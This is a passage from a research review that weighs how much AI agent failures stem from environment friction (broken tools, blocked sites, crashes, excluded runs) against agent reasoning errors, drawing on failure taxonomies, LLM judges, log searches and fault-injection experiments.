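Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, classify environment failures in detail. They group them as system execution errors, with separate labels for rate limits, refused authentication, service errors, missing resources, time-outs and badly configured tools. They annotated 148 runs of agents that searched the web or repaired software and found 841 errors. System execution errors were rare, while badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions together made up 42% of the total.

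This is weaker evidence against friction than it looks, because it counts errors rather than causes of failure. The runs contained more than five errors each on average, and a formatting slip counts as much as an outage that ends the run. If a single service error had ended each of 30 of the 148 runs, those errors would be under 4% of the total but would have stopped a fifth of the runs. Deshpande and colleagues warn that failures of outside services, though infrequent, can be catastrophic and hard to recover from. They rate about 44% of the errors in the formatting and instructions group as low in impact. They also added rules to the software agent's instructions, such as limits on the length of its output, to bring out more errors, so some of the 42% results from the study's design.

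Bi and colleagues include "execution failure" among their ten failure modes. It applies when a tool returns an error or an empty result, times out or denies permission. Their collection of 303 failed runs can't show how common this is among agents, because they created the failures by inserting faults into successful runs. They used all ten categories in roughly equal numbers, so about a tenth of the collection should be execution failures. The category is also wider than friction, since it includes errors that follow from invalid input by the agent.

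Failure categories can also bias the answer towards the environment. *Aegis* (2025) analyses 142 failed runs and presents all its categories as failures of interaction between agent and environment. It labels the first subtask that the agent did not complete and ignores mistakes that the agent corrected. An agent interacts with its environment in nearly everything it does, so the heading describes where the failures happened but not whether the agent or the environment was at fault. A reader who saw only the heading might blame the environment for all 142.

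### What human agreement can establish

To test their labels, Barke and colleagues had three annotators independently label 30 runs from the retail, cloud and web sources. The average pairwise agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89, which is high for a choice between nine categories. Another trained annotator would probably have produced much the same table, so the difference between 11% and 26% is not labelling noise.

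Agreement doesn't show that a label names the true cause, though. Three people who follow the same checklist will all file the lamp run under missing information, and it remains debatable whether that is friction. Some of the printed records are also less tidy than the kappa suggests:

- One cloud run classed as a system failure has a failed connection and a syntax error in the agent's query, and its annotators list both as the root cause.
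- One web run has 22 marked failures. The annotators trace it to the browsing agent's "inability to retrieve" an arrival time but class it as a failure to follow instructions. If the website did not show the time, it belongs under friction.
- One retail run has a malformed tool call as its root cause, although the published percentages leave no room for a malformed call among the retail failures.

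None of these would change the totals much, but they show that a label can depend on a subtle judgment about what the environment would have allowed.

MAST has a similar kappa of 0.88, but its annotators reached it by labelling five runs at a time, discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions between rounds. With the definitions fixed, agreement on new systems and tasks was 0.79, which is still good and probably a fairer guide to how the scheme works when other people use it.

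A more serious problem is that people can agree on a symptom whose causes differ. Wang and colleagues gave MAST labels to the 95 team runs whose origins they had traced. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 of them, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. A bad result was approved in all 44 runs, but preventing it would have required a different check for each cause.

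Labels of this kind can also hide problems in the environment. Wang and colleagues labelled 22 runs "premature termination", which sounds like an agent giving up, but 4 of those runs began with a fault in a tool or other interface. They found only 7 such faults in the whole sample, so someone who had only the MAST labels would have attributed more than half of the faults to agents stopping too soon.

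It is hard to agree on where a run went wrong. Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure within one step of the decisive step marked by human annotators in 59% of runs. The figure was 66% for shorter runs and 45% for longer ones. Their origin came earlier than the human-marked step in 37 runs and later in 11. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the error that the annotators marked. A run's category can change if the origin moves by a few steps, for example from a blocked website to an invented file path.

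### Automated judges

Barke and colleagues' annotators took 20 minutes or more to read a run by hand, so researchers would like language models to do it. So far the models have not been good enough to measure friction.

When GPT-5 judged the 170 runs with only a description of the categories, it chose the right one in 31% of retail runs, 36% of web runs, 47% of mixed runs and 59% of cloud runs. Barke and colleagues' system generates rules that a run should obey, such as that a count must match the tool's output, then gives the judge a list of violations. This raised the figures to at most 47% for retail, 46% for web, 59% for mixed and 66% for cloud runs.

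The errors are concentrated in the categories that matter here. In the retail runs, the judge never correctly labeled a run with missing information or a missing tool, in three attempts at each, with or without the list of violations. Those 15 runs are all but one of the retail runs in the broad count. If the judge assigned them to reasoning categories instead, a fully automated study of the same runs would have put friction at about 3% rather than 41%. Errors also occur in the other direction, as when the agent mistakenly treated a PDF as downloaded and the automated system attributed the failure to the content filter.

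Other tests give similar or worse results. Deshpande and colleagues asked models to find every error in a run and name its type and location, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Bi and colleagues found that plain judges built on GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 chose the correct one of ten failure types in 18% to 21% of runs, with GPT-5.1 doing no better than GPT-4o. Their own system, which converts the run into a structured graph before checking it, reached 42% to 46%. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models can sometimes identify broad categories of failure in debates between agents but struggle with finer ones, especially when deciding whether a later response repaired an earlier mistake.

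Cemri and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts 94% of the time, but it had an easier task than picking the one event that caused a failure. Friction's share depends on that harder choice. The judge only had to decide whether each of the 14 modes was present in a run. The published precision and recall imply that a mode was present in only about 16% of cases, so a judge that always answered "absent" would have scored about 84%. The kappa of 0.77, which corrects for this, is still respectable and shows that a model with good examples can recognise symptoms.

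Most of these judges date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. Until somebody tests them on labelled runs that include missing information and blocked access, the share of failures that an unchecked judge attributes to friction deserves little weight.

### The same runs under different names

Several of these studies share data. Of Wang and colleagues' 95 team runs, 88 came from Who&When and 7 from MAST's collection. Barke and colleagues took more than half of their 170 runs from the same two collections. All 44 of their web runs and 10 of their mixed runs came from Who&When, and the other 35 mixed runs came from MAST's collection. At least 15 of the long web runs must be in both studies, because the two samples together are larger than the set they came from. Bi and colleagues also test their system on Who&When.

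Barke and colleagues' narrow count of 11%, which is close to Wang and colleagues' 8.4%, is therefore partly a second reading of the same failures. Because the two teams labelled them separately, we can learn something about the labelling from the comparison, but much less about how often agents in general meet broken tools.

The 81 retail and cloud runs are new and share no data with the earlier studies. Their narrow count is 7 (8.6%), very close to the figures for the terminal and team runs. The closeness is again partly luck, because the 8.6% averages two quite different settings, at 3% and 14%, but outside blockers remain a small minority of the failures. The broad count is 30 (37%). It is far less settled, because in 21 of those 30 runs the agent lacked information that somebody might have been able to give it.

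## Counting obstacles in agent logs

Reading runs closely is slow, so researchers studying thousands of them use language models to search the logs. These searches usually apply the presence rule, which counts any failed run that contains an obstacle. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found an environmental barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Tracing failures to their source gave only 8% to 9%, but the two results don't conflict, because a run can contain a barrier and fail for another reason. On one of the Leaderboard's benchmarks, a rough calculation suggests that about 70% of the failed runs with a barrier would have failed even without it.

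### Barriers in 1,634 transcripts

The Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton University, tests many models on the same benchmarks with the same software. Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 runs and searched 1,634 of them, from three benchmarks, for barriers. In AssistantBench, agents answer questions by browsing the live web. In SciCode, they write programs for scientific problems. In CORE-Bench, they install and run the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results.

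GPT-5 read the logs and flagged runs according to a written rule for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the barrier flag requires | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | No final answer, for a reason other than repeated failed clicks or the step limit | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | An impassable limit that blocks a necessary tool, such as a missing package | 43.8% | 28.0% |
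| CORE-Bench | An impassable problem, such as software that will not install | 40.3% | 10.6% |

On AssistantBench, failed runs have the flag about 25 times as often as successful ones. Much of that ratio follows from how the flag is defined, because a run gets it only if it has no final answer, and an agent that gives no answer can hardly score. The ratio is therefore weaker evidence that the environment causes failures than it appears. In the 2.3% of successful runs that have the flag, presumably either the judge made a mistake or the answer reached the grader some other way.

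The AssistantBench rule also identifies crashes by elimination. If an agent gave no answer, didn't keep repeating a failed click and didn't run out of steps, the judge infers that the browser or harness crashed. That will often be right, but a model that ended its run with badly formatted output could also meet those conditions.

The rule also misses real obstacles. In one printed run, a Claude Opus model had to find the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island over a two-year period, according to the property site Zillow. The site's bot detection blocked it from the records. On the last of its 20 steps, the agent explained this and marked the task as unsuccessful. The rule does not flag a barrier in this run because the agent submitted a final message. The benchmark graded the explanation as a wrong answer. The agent's benchmark instructions called for an empty reply if the information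 could not be found, but its harness instructions called for a reply marked as unsuccessful.

The other two rules, which both require the problem to be impassable, are closer to the ordinary meaning of a barrier. Even so, GPT-5 flagged 10.6% of successful CORE-Bench runs and 28.0% of successful SciCode runs. Kapoor and colleagues count a SciCode run as successful if the agent solved at least one part of the problem, so a barrier could have blocked the other parts. Success on CORE-Bench means completing the whole task, so the agents in the flagged runs must have found a way around the barrier, or GPT-5 was wrong to call it impassable.

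The rates in the table are estimates, because nobody checked the judge's barrier flags by hand. The researchers did check samples of three other flags, covering violated instructions and whether agents verified their work, and agreed with 87% to 100% of them. Those checks measured how many flags were right, but not how many cases the judge missed. GPT-5 also made many errors as a judge in Barke and colleagues' tests, although noticing a barrier is easier than choosing the cause of a failure.

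### The excess share

A better measure than the raw 40% is the number of extra failures among runs with a barrier. If those runs fail no more often than the others, the barriers probably did little harm. If they fail much more often, the difference gives a rough idea of how many failures the barriers might explain. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate what share of disease cases an exposure could account for:

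excess share = P(flag | failure) × (1 − P(failure | no flag) / P(failure | flag))

The first term is the share of failed runs that were flagged, which is 40.3% for CORE-Bench. The bracketed term is the fraction of those failures in excess of the number expected if flagged runs had failed at the same rate as unflagged ones.

Kapoor and colleagues report the shares of failures and successes that were flagged, but the formula also requires the failure rates of flagged and unflagged runs, which depend on the overall success rate. The 12 model settings they tested in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, succeeded on about 26.5% of tasks on average. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include 735 failures and 265 successes. Barriers would be flagged in 296 of the failures and 28 of the successes, or 324 runs in all.

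The remaining 676 runs would include 439 failures, a rate of 65%. At that rate, about 210 of the 324 runs with a barrier would have failed, instead of 296. The 86 extra failures are 12% of all 735 failures.

The result changes a good deal with the assumed success rate:

| Success rate | Failure rate with a barrier | Failure rate without | Excess share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 86% | 5% |
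| 26.5% | 91% | 65% | 12% |
| 30% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 50% | 79% | 40% | 20% |

When nearly every run would fail even without barriers, barriers can't prevent many successes. As agents improve, the same pattern of flags would imply a larger role for barriers, although better agents would presumably also get past more barriers.

For SciCode, the published figures imply that between 31% and 48% of runs solved at least one part of the problem. That puts the excess share between 8% and 12%, compared with a raw rate of 43.8%. The calculation would be misleading for AssistantBench because its flag depends heavily on the outcome.

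Tool-use errors also appear to explain fewer failures when failed runs are compared with successful ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports tool-use errors in "upwards of 50% of failed tasks" in many evaluations. In Kapoor and colleagues' data, agents misused their tools in 89.7% of failed CORE-Bench runs, but also in 83.9% of successful ones, so the excess share is only about 13%. On SciCode, every successful run contained a tool error, compared with 97.7% of failed runs, so there is no excess.

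### Why an excess is not a cause

The excess share would match the removal rule, which depends on what would have happened without the obstacle, only if runs with and without barriers were otherwise alike, and they probably aren't. A paper whose code relies on many outdated packages is more likely to produce a barrier, and it may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons. Agents can also create their own barriers, for example by installing the wrong version of a package. GPT-5 had the whole log when it classified problems as passable or impassable, so it may have been more likely to call the same problem impassable when the agent went on to fail.

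All of these would make the excess share too high. Barriers that the judge overlooked could make it too low.

Many of the runs with a barrier also contain mistakes by the agent. Among failed CORE-Bench runs, 89.7% have a tool-use flag, which excludes true environment problems, and 40.3% have a barrier flag. These sum to 130%, so at least 30% of the failed runs, or about three-quarters of those with a barrier, must have both. Many of the tool-use mistakes were probably harmless, since they are also common in successful runs, but the overlap means that a barrier flag alone does little to show whether the environment caused the failure.

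Kapoor and colleagues write that they can't tell whether fixing a problem would have led to success or just exposed the next error. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and replay the run, which was beyond their computing budget.

Later results on CORE-Bench give some idea of how impassable the barriers were. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the Leaderboard's team in December 2025, reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. After the team corrected the grading, the Claude Code score rose to 95%. Of the 45 tasks, the team found only one impossible to reproduce, because the dataset was no longer at its web address. The agent failed two others, where it had trouble with package dependencies and with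 identifying the right results.

So a better model in a more suitable harness could probably have gotten past most of the problems that GPT-5 had flagged as impassable. A package conflict that one agent resolves and another doesn't is partly a test of skill, even if both logs show an installation error. The harness also mattered a great deal for this model, but it didn't help every model. Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, and the team doesn't know why.

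On eight tasks, the automatic grader rejected answers that the team later accepted as correct. The agent had succeeded in those runs, so anyone who sorted them by cause of failure would have wrongly blamed friction or reasoning.

### Runs that never reach the data

A log search can exaggerate friction, but it can also miss friction in runs that researchers have discarded. Crashed runs often leave incomplete records, and researchers usually discard them because they want to study the agent, not their own servers. This is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes some of the clearest cases of broken infrastructure from the count.

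In the study by Zhao and colleagues, annotators attributed 9.4% of coding failures to the environment. The researchers planned 5,040 runs (240 tasks, each with 21 pairings of model and harness) but ended up with 3,843. The other 1,197, nearly a quarter, stopped abnormally or never finished, mainly because of problems with the infrastructure or the harness.

The missing runs could greatly increase the share of failures caused by the environment. If the 3,843 completed runs failed at the same 66% rate as the annotated ones, there would be about 2,536 failures. If the environment caused 9.4% of those, it would account for about 238. Counting all 1,197 missing runs as environment failures too would bring the total to 1,435 out of 3,733 failures, or 38%.

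This 38% is an upper-end illustration, not an estimate. Many of the excluded runs can be restarted, and a restarted run might succeed or might fail because of the agent's reasoning. If the excluded runs had gone like the others once the infrastructure worked, friction's share would have stayed at 9.4%. Some of the excluded runs were also time-outs, which can happen because the agent is slow or stuck in a loop. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out time-outs and incomplete runs may bias their results.

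Their choice of tasks also excluded many of the infrastructure problems. Only 75 (4%) of the 1,869 possible runs are missing on the 89 tasks they kept and annotated, compared with 35% on the other 151 tasks. If just those 75 missing runs counted as friction, friction's share would be about 15%.

Other researchers discard runs on a similar scale. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which examines results from Terminal-Bench, keeps only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a time-out by the agent. It excludes sandbox crashes, login errors, interruptions at the model's provider and similar faults, which make up roughly 27% of the original runs. In 11.8% of the time-outs that were graded, the agent had already done enough to pass.

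How much these exclusions matter depends partly on when the fault occurs. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how environments influence models' behaviour, about 6% of runs failed to complete. More than 95% of the errors came from outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch the model's access key. They came in bursts during which every new run failed. The researchers infer that most of these runs stopped before the model had written anything. Such runs contain no evidence about the agent and can be restarted later. Retrying immediately allowed only another 1% of runs to finish, probably because the second attempt often hit the same outage.

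A fault in the middle of a run is harder to dismiss. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the service that supplied a robot's vision went offline. The agent correctly reported that vision was down, and the grader recorded a failure. In the project's first run, the researchers also scored 30 episodes as failures because the connection to the model had broken. They then adopted the rule that infrastructure failures are "rerun, never counted". This rule makes the experiment a fairer test of the agent, but in a warehouse the same faults would still leave parcels undelivered.

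Restarting an agent can also be riskier in real work than on a benchmark, where the test environment can be reset first. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored from an earlier checkpoint may repeat actions that had already taken effect, including payments.

A crash does not always mean a lost success. In its work on *infrastructure noise* (2026), Anthropic varied the limits on computing resources while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs under strict limits and 2.1% under limits three times as high, but the success rate didn't clearly improve. Most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

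Benchmark designers can remove much of this friction. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in 2026, gives agents eight hours per task and more suitable amounts of memory and processing power. The strongest models now rarely time out, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceed the length limit. A failure count from the new version would show less friction than one from an older version, even with identical agents.

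Faults in the tasks themselves are harder to detect because they don't crash anything. In a shorter paper also titled *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some instructions were too restrictive, some tests were incomplete, and some environments had changed because outside software was updated after the benchmark's release. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. A human-written solution that works on the day of release therefore protects against friction less than it seems to. An annotator who trusted the benchmark would probably have blamed the agent for some of the failures these defects caused.

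### The content-filter crashes

Obstacles that remain in a dataset can also be mistaken for an agent's own mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues warn that this happens with rate limits, which cap how often a program may call a model. If an agent reaches the limit and its software neither retries nor reports the error, the benchmark records a wrong answer.

The content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues found in Who&When are a much larger case. They happened in Magentic-One, whose lead agent regularly prompts its model to review the team's progress. A run stopped when the provider's filter rejected one of these requests, and the experiment script then usually printed its own final answer.

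They searched the text of all 184 runs for this crash. The error leaves a fixed message in the log, so the search, unlike the barrier flags, didn't rely on a language model's judgment. The message appeared in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) but in none of the other 126, which came from teams built with different software. Both sets of teams answered questions from the same two benchmarks, so question difficulty alone can't explain the difference. The combination of harness and provider seems a likelier explanation.

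In the collection, most of these runs are labeled as the fault of an agent other than the one the filter cut off, usually the one that browsed the web. Researchers who test automatic diagnosis on the collection may therefore credit a method for identifying the browsing agent as the cause in a run that ended with a provider's error.

The filter may not have caused all 26 failures. Wang and colleagues recorded a harness fault as a second, independent cause in only eight of the runs they read in full. Nobody has rerun the tasks with the filter off to see how many of the teams would have found the right answer if allowed to continue.

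Including the crashes raises the count. Wang and colleagues' narrow count of friction, which excludes crashes, was 8 of 95 failures. Their figures imply that 16 of the 95 ended with an answer from the script. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 17% and 25% of the failures involved at least one of these problems, which is two to three times the share found by looking for the origin of each failure in the same runs.

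Wang and colleagues recommend reporting agents' errors separately from runs that the harness ended. This would leave the annotators' judgments unchanged. Readers could then see how agents fail when the infrastructure works and how often it breaks down, including in the excluded runs.

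## Experiments that change the environment or break the tools

Someone who reads the log of a failed run can only guess whether better tools would have prevented the failure. Researchers can test the environment's effect by keeping the model and tasks the same, changing the environment, and comparing success rates. This applies the removal rule to a whole set of tasks. It can't show which runs succeeded because of the change, but it shows roughly how many failures depended on the environment.

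Some experiments improve the environment, while others damage it on purpose, which researchers call fault injection. Both can change success rates substantially. However, the same faults lower some agents' success rates far more than others', and in one experiment agents regained most of their lost success when they were told what had gone wrong, even though nothing was repaired.

### Improving the environment

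*Aegis* sorted its 142 failed runs in order to find changes that would help agents without altering the model. The runs come from five benchmarks, in which agents handle airline bookings, shop orders, files, business records and medical records. The researchers made three changes to these environments:

- They showed the agent more of the environment's state. A tool that returns some of a patient's records now also reports how many there are, and the `cd` command reports the agent's new folder and lists its contents.
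- They moved routine computation into the tools. A product search also returns the products sorted by price, and the airline's system rejects changes that break its rules.
- They bundled likely actions. Looking up a shopper's profile also returns the shopper's orders, which saves a step.

With these changes, the success rates of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 rose by an average of 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the benchmark. On the 150 tasks the researchers had studied, GPT-4.1's failures fell from 53 to 32, a gain of 14 percentage points, or 22% more successes. The published average gain for all three models on those tasks is 11.8%, which is closer to the first figure, so the published gains are almost certainly in percentage points.

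The gain was smaller on new tasks. The researchers designed the changes around 30 tasks from each benchmark and held back 20 for testing. On the held-back tasks, the average gain was 7.0 points, or about 21 more successes in 300 runs if each model tried each task once. The 6.7% to 12.5% figure averages both sets, so it partly reflects tasks the changes were designed around. Twenty tasks per benchmark are too few to tell which environments benefited most.

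Not all of the gain came from removing friction. The published counts for GPT-4.1 on the 150 studied tasks show which failures went away:

| Cause of failure | Change aimed at it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the data, or lost track of its location | More visible state | 16 | 3 |
| Mishandled data it had, or broke a rule | Computation in tools | 18 | 10 |
| Ran out of steps or tokens | Bundled actions | 12 | 8 |
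| Did not follow the user's instructions | None | 7 | 11 |
| **Total** | | 53 | 32 |

Ten of the 16 failures in the first row come from the medical benchmark, where a tool returned only part of a patient's record by default and agents often didn't realise it. That is a fair example of friction, although a more careful agent might have checked. The failures in the second row differ because the agent already had the numbers and the rules. The researchers write that they aimed to "minimize the amount of reasoning" the agent has to do, and a tool that sorts prices reduces it.

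They also found that when they gave the model only the relevant data, it could reliably do the calculations it had previously got wrong. They conclude that the other material in a long run distracts it. This makes the failures easier to fix, but they are still reasoning failures, since nothing was missing or blocked. So if a better environment improves results, that doesn't prove the old environment was at fault.

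The rows aren't separate measurements, because the researchers made all the changes together and fixing one problem can expose another. For example, once the medical agents could find the complete records, four runs used up their allowance because there was more to read.

The more verbose `cd` command would probably have helped the GPT-5 agent that built a website in the wrong folder, even though the agent's failure began with a false assumption.

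### Changing only the harness

Changing the harness can also reveal failures that aren't due to the model alone. On the 89 coding tasks that Zhao and colleagues used, GPT-5 passed 34% in MiniSWE, 39% in Terminus 2 and 45% in OpenHands. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate ranged from 19% to 40%, while the rates for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder varied by only two percentage points.

On average, a model scored about 10 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Within a single harness, the best and worst models were 14 to 17 points apart, but a range across seven models would tend to be wider than one across three harnesses. Taken at face value, these gaps suggest that the choice of harness mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

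Some of this is probably luck, since each figure rests on one run per task. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on software repairs, then reran them with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. The 11-point gap for GPT-5, about ten tasks out of 89, could easily be partly chance, but the 21-point gap for Gemini is harder to attribute to chance.

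Liu and Han did find real effects in particular pairings of model and harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in a harness called OpenCode than in the other two. The lower score was associated with responses that hit the output limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. An annotator could easily mistake such a run for one in which the model gave up. Yet on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other two harnesses.

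Other comparisons also disagree about how much the harness matters. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on Terminal-Bench in one harness but lost in three others, by as much as 30 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, attributes 32% of the variance in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. The average effect can be small even when the effects in some pairings of model and harness are large, especially if they run in opposite directions. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 52,168 runs, also reports that the ranking of harnesses changes with the model and the benchmark.

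Upgrading the model often has a larger effect than any of these. *Aegis* compares its gains favourably with the 2% to 3% improvement from o1 to o3 on airline and retail tasks, but other upgrades have raised success far more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same harness raised success on software repairs from 49.0% to 73.2%.

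A harness can also change how an agent fails without changing how often. In one set of tests in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model acted too early in 66% of runs in its own developer's harness and 29% in a neutral one. But the share of runs in which it never acted rose from 1% to 37%, so the total failure rate barely changed. Both failures look like reasoning errors in a log, but the harness largely determined which one occurred. A table of failure types therefore describes a model in a particular harness, even when every category is about the agent's own behavior.

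### A broken tool with another route open

Besides improving the environment to see what agents could do with fewer obstacles, researchers can inject faults to measure how well agents cope with them. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) always left the agent another way to finish the task, so a capable enough agent would have performed as well with the faults as without them.

The experiment used 830 test questions built from a public collection of database queries. To answer them, the agent had to search a library of 4,450 functions and call the ones it needed. Each question had at least two solutions that shared no functions, either one function that answered it directly or a chain of simpler ones. When the agent tried a function that would work, the environment could disable it and return a plain message that the function was unavailable and the agent should try another.

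All five models did much worse when this happened:

| Model | No faults | With faults | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 30.3 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 22.1 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 25.1 | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 28.8 | 44.9% |

Agents mostly failed while looking for a replacement function. In 53% to 66% of failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. In comparatively few failures, the agent found the right functions but called them incorrectly or in the wrong order. These shares include failures that would have happened without the faults. Gemini failed 28.6% of the questions even with every function working, about half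 its failure rate with faults.

When the researchers put the three relevant functions in the prompt, so that the agent had nothing to search for, the same kind of fault hardly reduced Qwen 2.5's performance. The loss grew as they added irrelevant functions. The function was equally broken in both cases, so the size of the loss depended on how hard the alternative was to find and how well the agent could search for it.

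When no solution remained, Llama 3.3 often stopped before using all its allowed steps, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept searching. The models in this experiment are old, and the researchers did not fully test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Timeouts, wrong data and refused access

Experiments from 2026 use newer models and a wider range of faults. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave agents 400 tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as travel, finance and shopping. They broke one tool on the agent's route, or one per branch in the most complex tasks. The broken tool returned either an error message or wrong data in the normal format, either once or every time. If the fault happened once, the agent only had to call the tool again.

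They also repeated the faulty runs with a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover. The success rates for two of the models, rounded, were:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | n/a | 71% | n/a |
| Error message, once | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error message, every time | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
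| Wrong data, once | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Wrong data, every time | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

Wrong data hurt performance far more than error messages did, even when one more call would have returned the right data. The warning raised Gemini's success rate with a single piece of wrong data from 7% to 43%, although the tools stayed the same. Evidently, many of the unwarned agents could have recovered but didn't doubt the data.

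In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models attempted 24 tasks with at most one fault each, over 1,920 trials. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of that 58.8% may not be real detection.

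Some missed faults of this kind are not reasoning failures. An agent can notice that a fuel reading exceeds the size of the tank, but it may have no way to tell that a balance is 30% too low. If no other source could have revealed the error, better reasoning would not have helped, and the failure counts as friction. Standard repairs don't help with every fault either. For the weakest agent that Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested in *AgentCheck*, automatic retries raised success on timeout faults to 100%, from as low as 30%, but success with stale data stayed at 30% or 40% with every repair they tried.

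Recovery looks much better in Kraishan's experiment than in Zhu and colleagues'. When nothing was broken, two runs of the same model and task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. With a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, the rate was about 60%, within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced it, to 39.9%. Except for the missing tool, each fault occurred only once, and later calls worked normally. The measure also covers only what the agent did to its environment, so an agent that gave the user a wrong number could still count as having recovered.

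*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under much harsher conditions. Each tool call had a 40% chance of going wrong, with at most five faults per task. The faults included timeouts, refused logins and stale data. Across seven models and ten groups of tasks, success rates fell in 69 of the 70 pairings, by as much as 46.7 points. The researchers call the test intentionally severe, and it doesn't measure how often such faults occur in real work. If faults lowered the success rate by 40 points but affected only one run in twenty, they would add only two failures per hundred runs.

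Refused access is harder to test because the right response may be to stop. Chen and colleagues created tasks in which every route was blocked and the agent should have passed the problem to a person. But the benchmarks' graders give no credit for stopping, so they used these tasks only for training. Zhu and colleagues count stopping as success when no route remains, but they don't treat refused permission as a separate fault. These experiments therefore test whether agents can get past an obstacle more than whether they recognise one they shouldn't try to get past.

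The evidence that newer models recover better is mixed. In *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o solved 35.9% of 1,106 tasks with faulty tools, and the newer GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% of the same tasks. The gain could come from better tool use in general rather than better recovery. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall robustness score of seven models (0.77), but DeepSeek V4 Flash (0.67) scored slightly below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.69). All seven did worst with corrupted tool output.

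Larger models and longer deliberation haven't closed the gap either. Among six open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 5 points more recovery. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) compared two OpenAI open-weight models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. In Kraishan's three matched pairs, the reasoning models changed course more often after a fault than their non-reasoning counterparts but noticed fewer faults, and both recovered about equally often.

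Results are better for narrower skills. When a payment or similar request times out, the agent may not know whether it went through, and repeating it could charge the customer twice. Some services accept a key that lets them recognise a repeated request. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key in all 40 decisions. A third, Luna, did so in 39 of 40 when the prompt called another key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called that key a "Candidate recovery key". The test used four invented software tasks, so it doesn't establish how these models behave elsewhere. None of the fault experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may recover considerably better.

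### Failures with two causes

Tian and colleagues tested more directly whether the faults they introduced had made tasks impossible or whether the agents had misjudged what was wrong. Every task with a fault could still be solved, for example by retrying, using another tool or checking one source against another. On a sample of 200 tasks, the faults lowered the scores of five models by between 35 and 50 points. The researchers then gave one of two kinds of help to the agents that had failed.

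Ten extra rounds of interaction added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. A short hint that named the fault added 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering about 60% to 80% of the loss. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, reached 84% with the hint and 52% with the extra rounds. So most of these agents could deal with the fault once they knew what it was, but extra rounds alone rarely helped them identify it.

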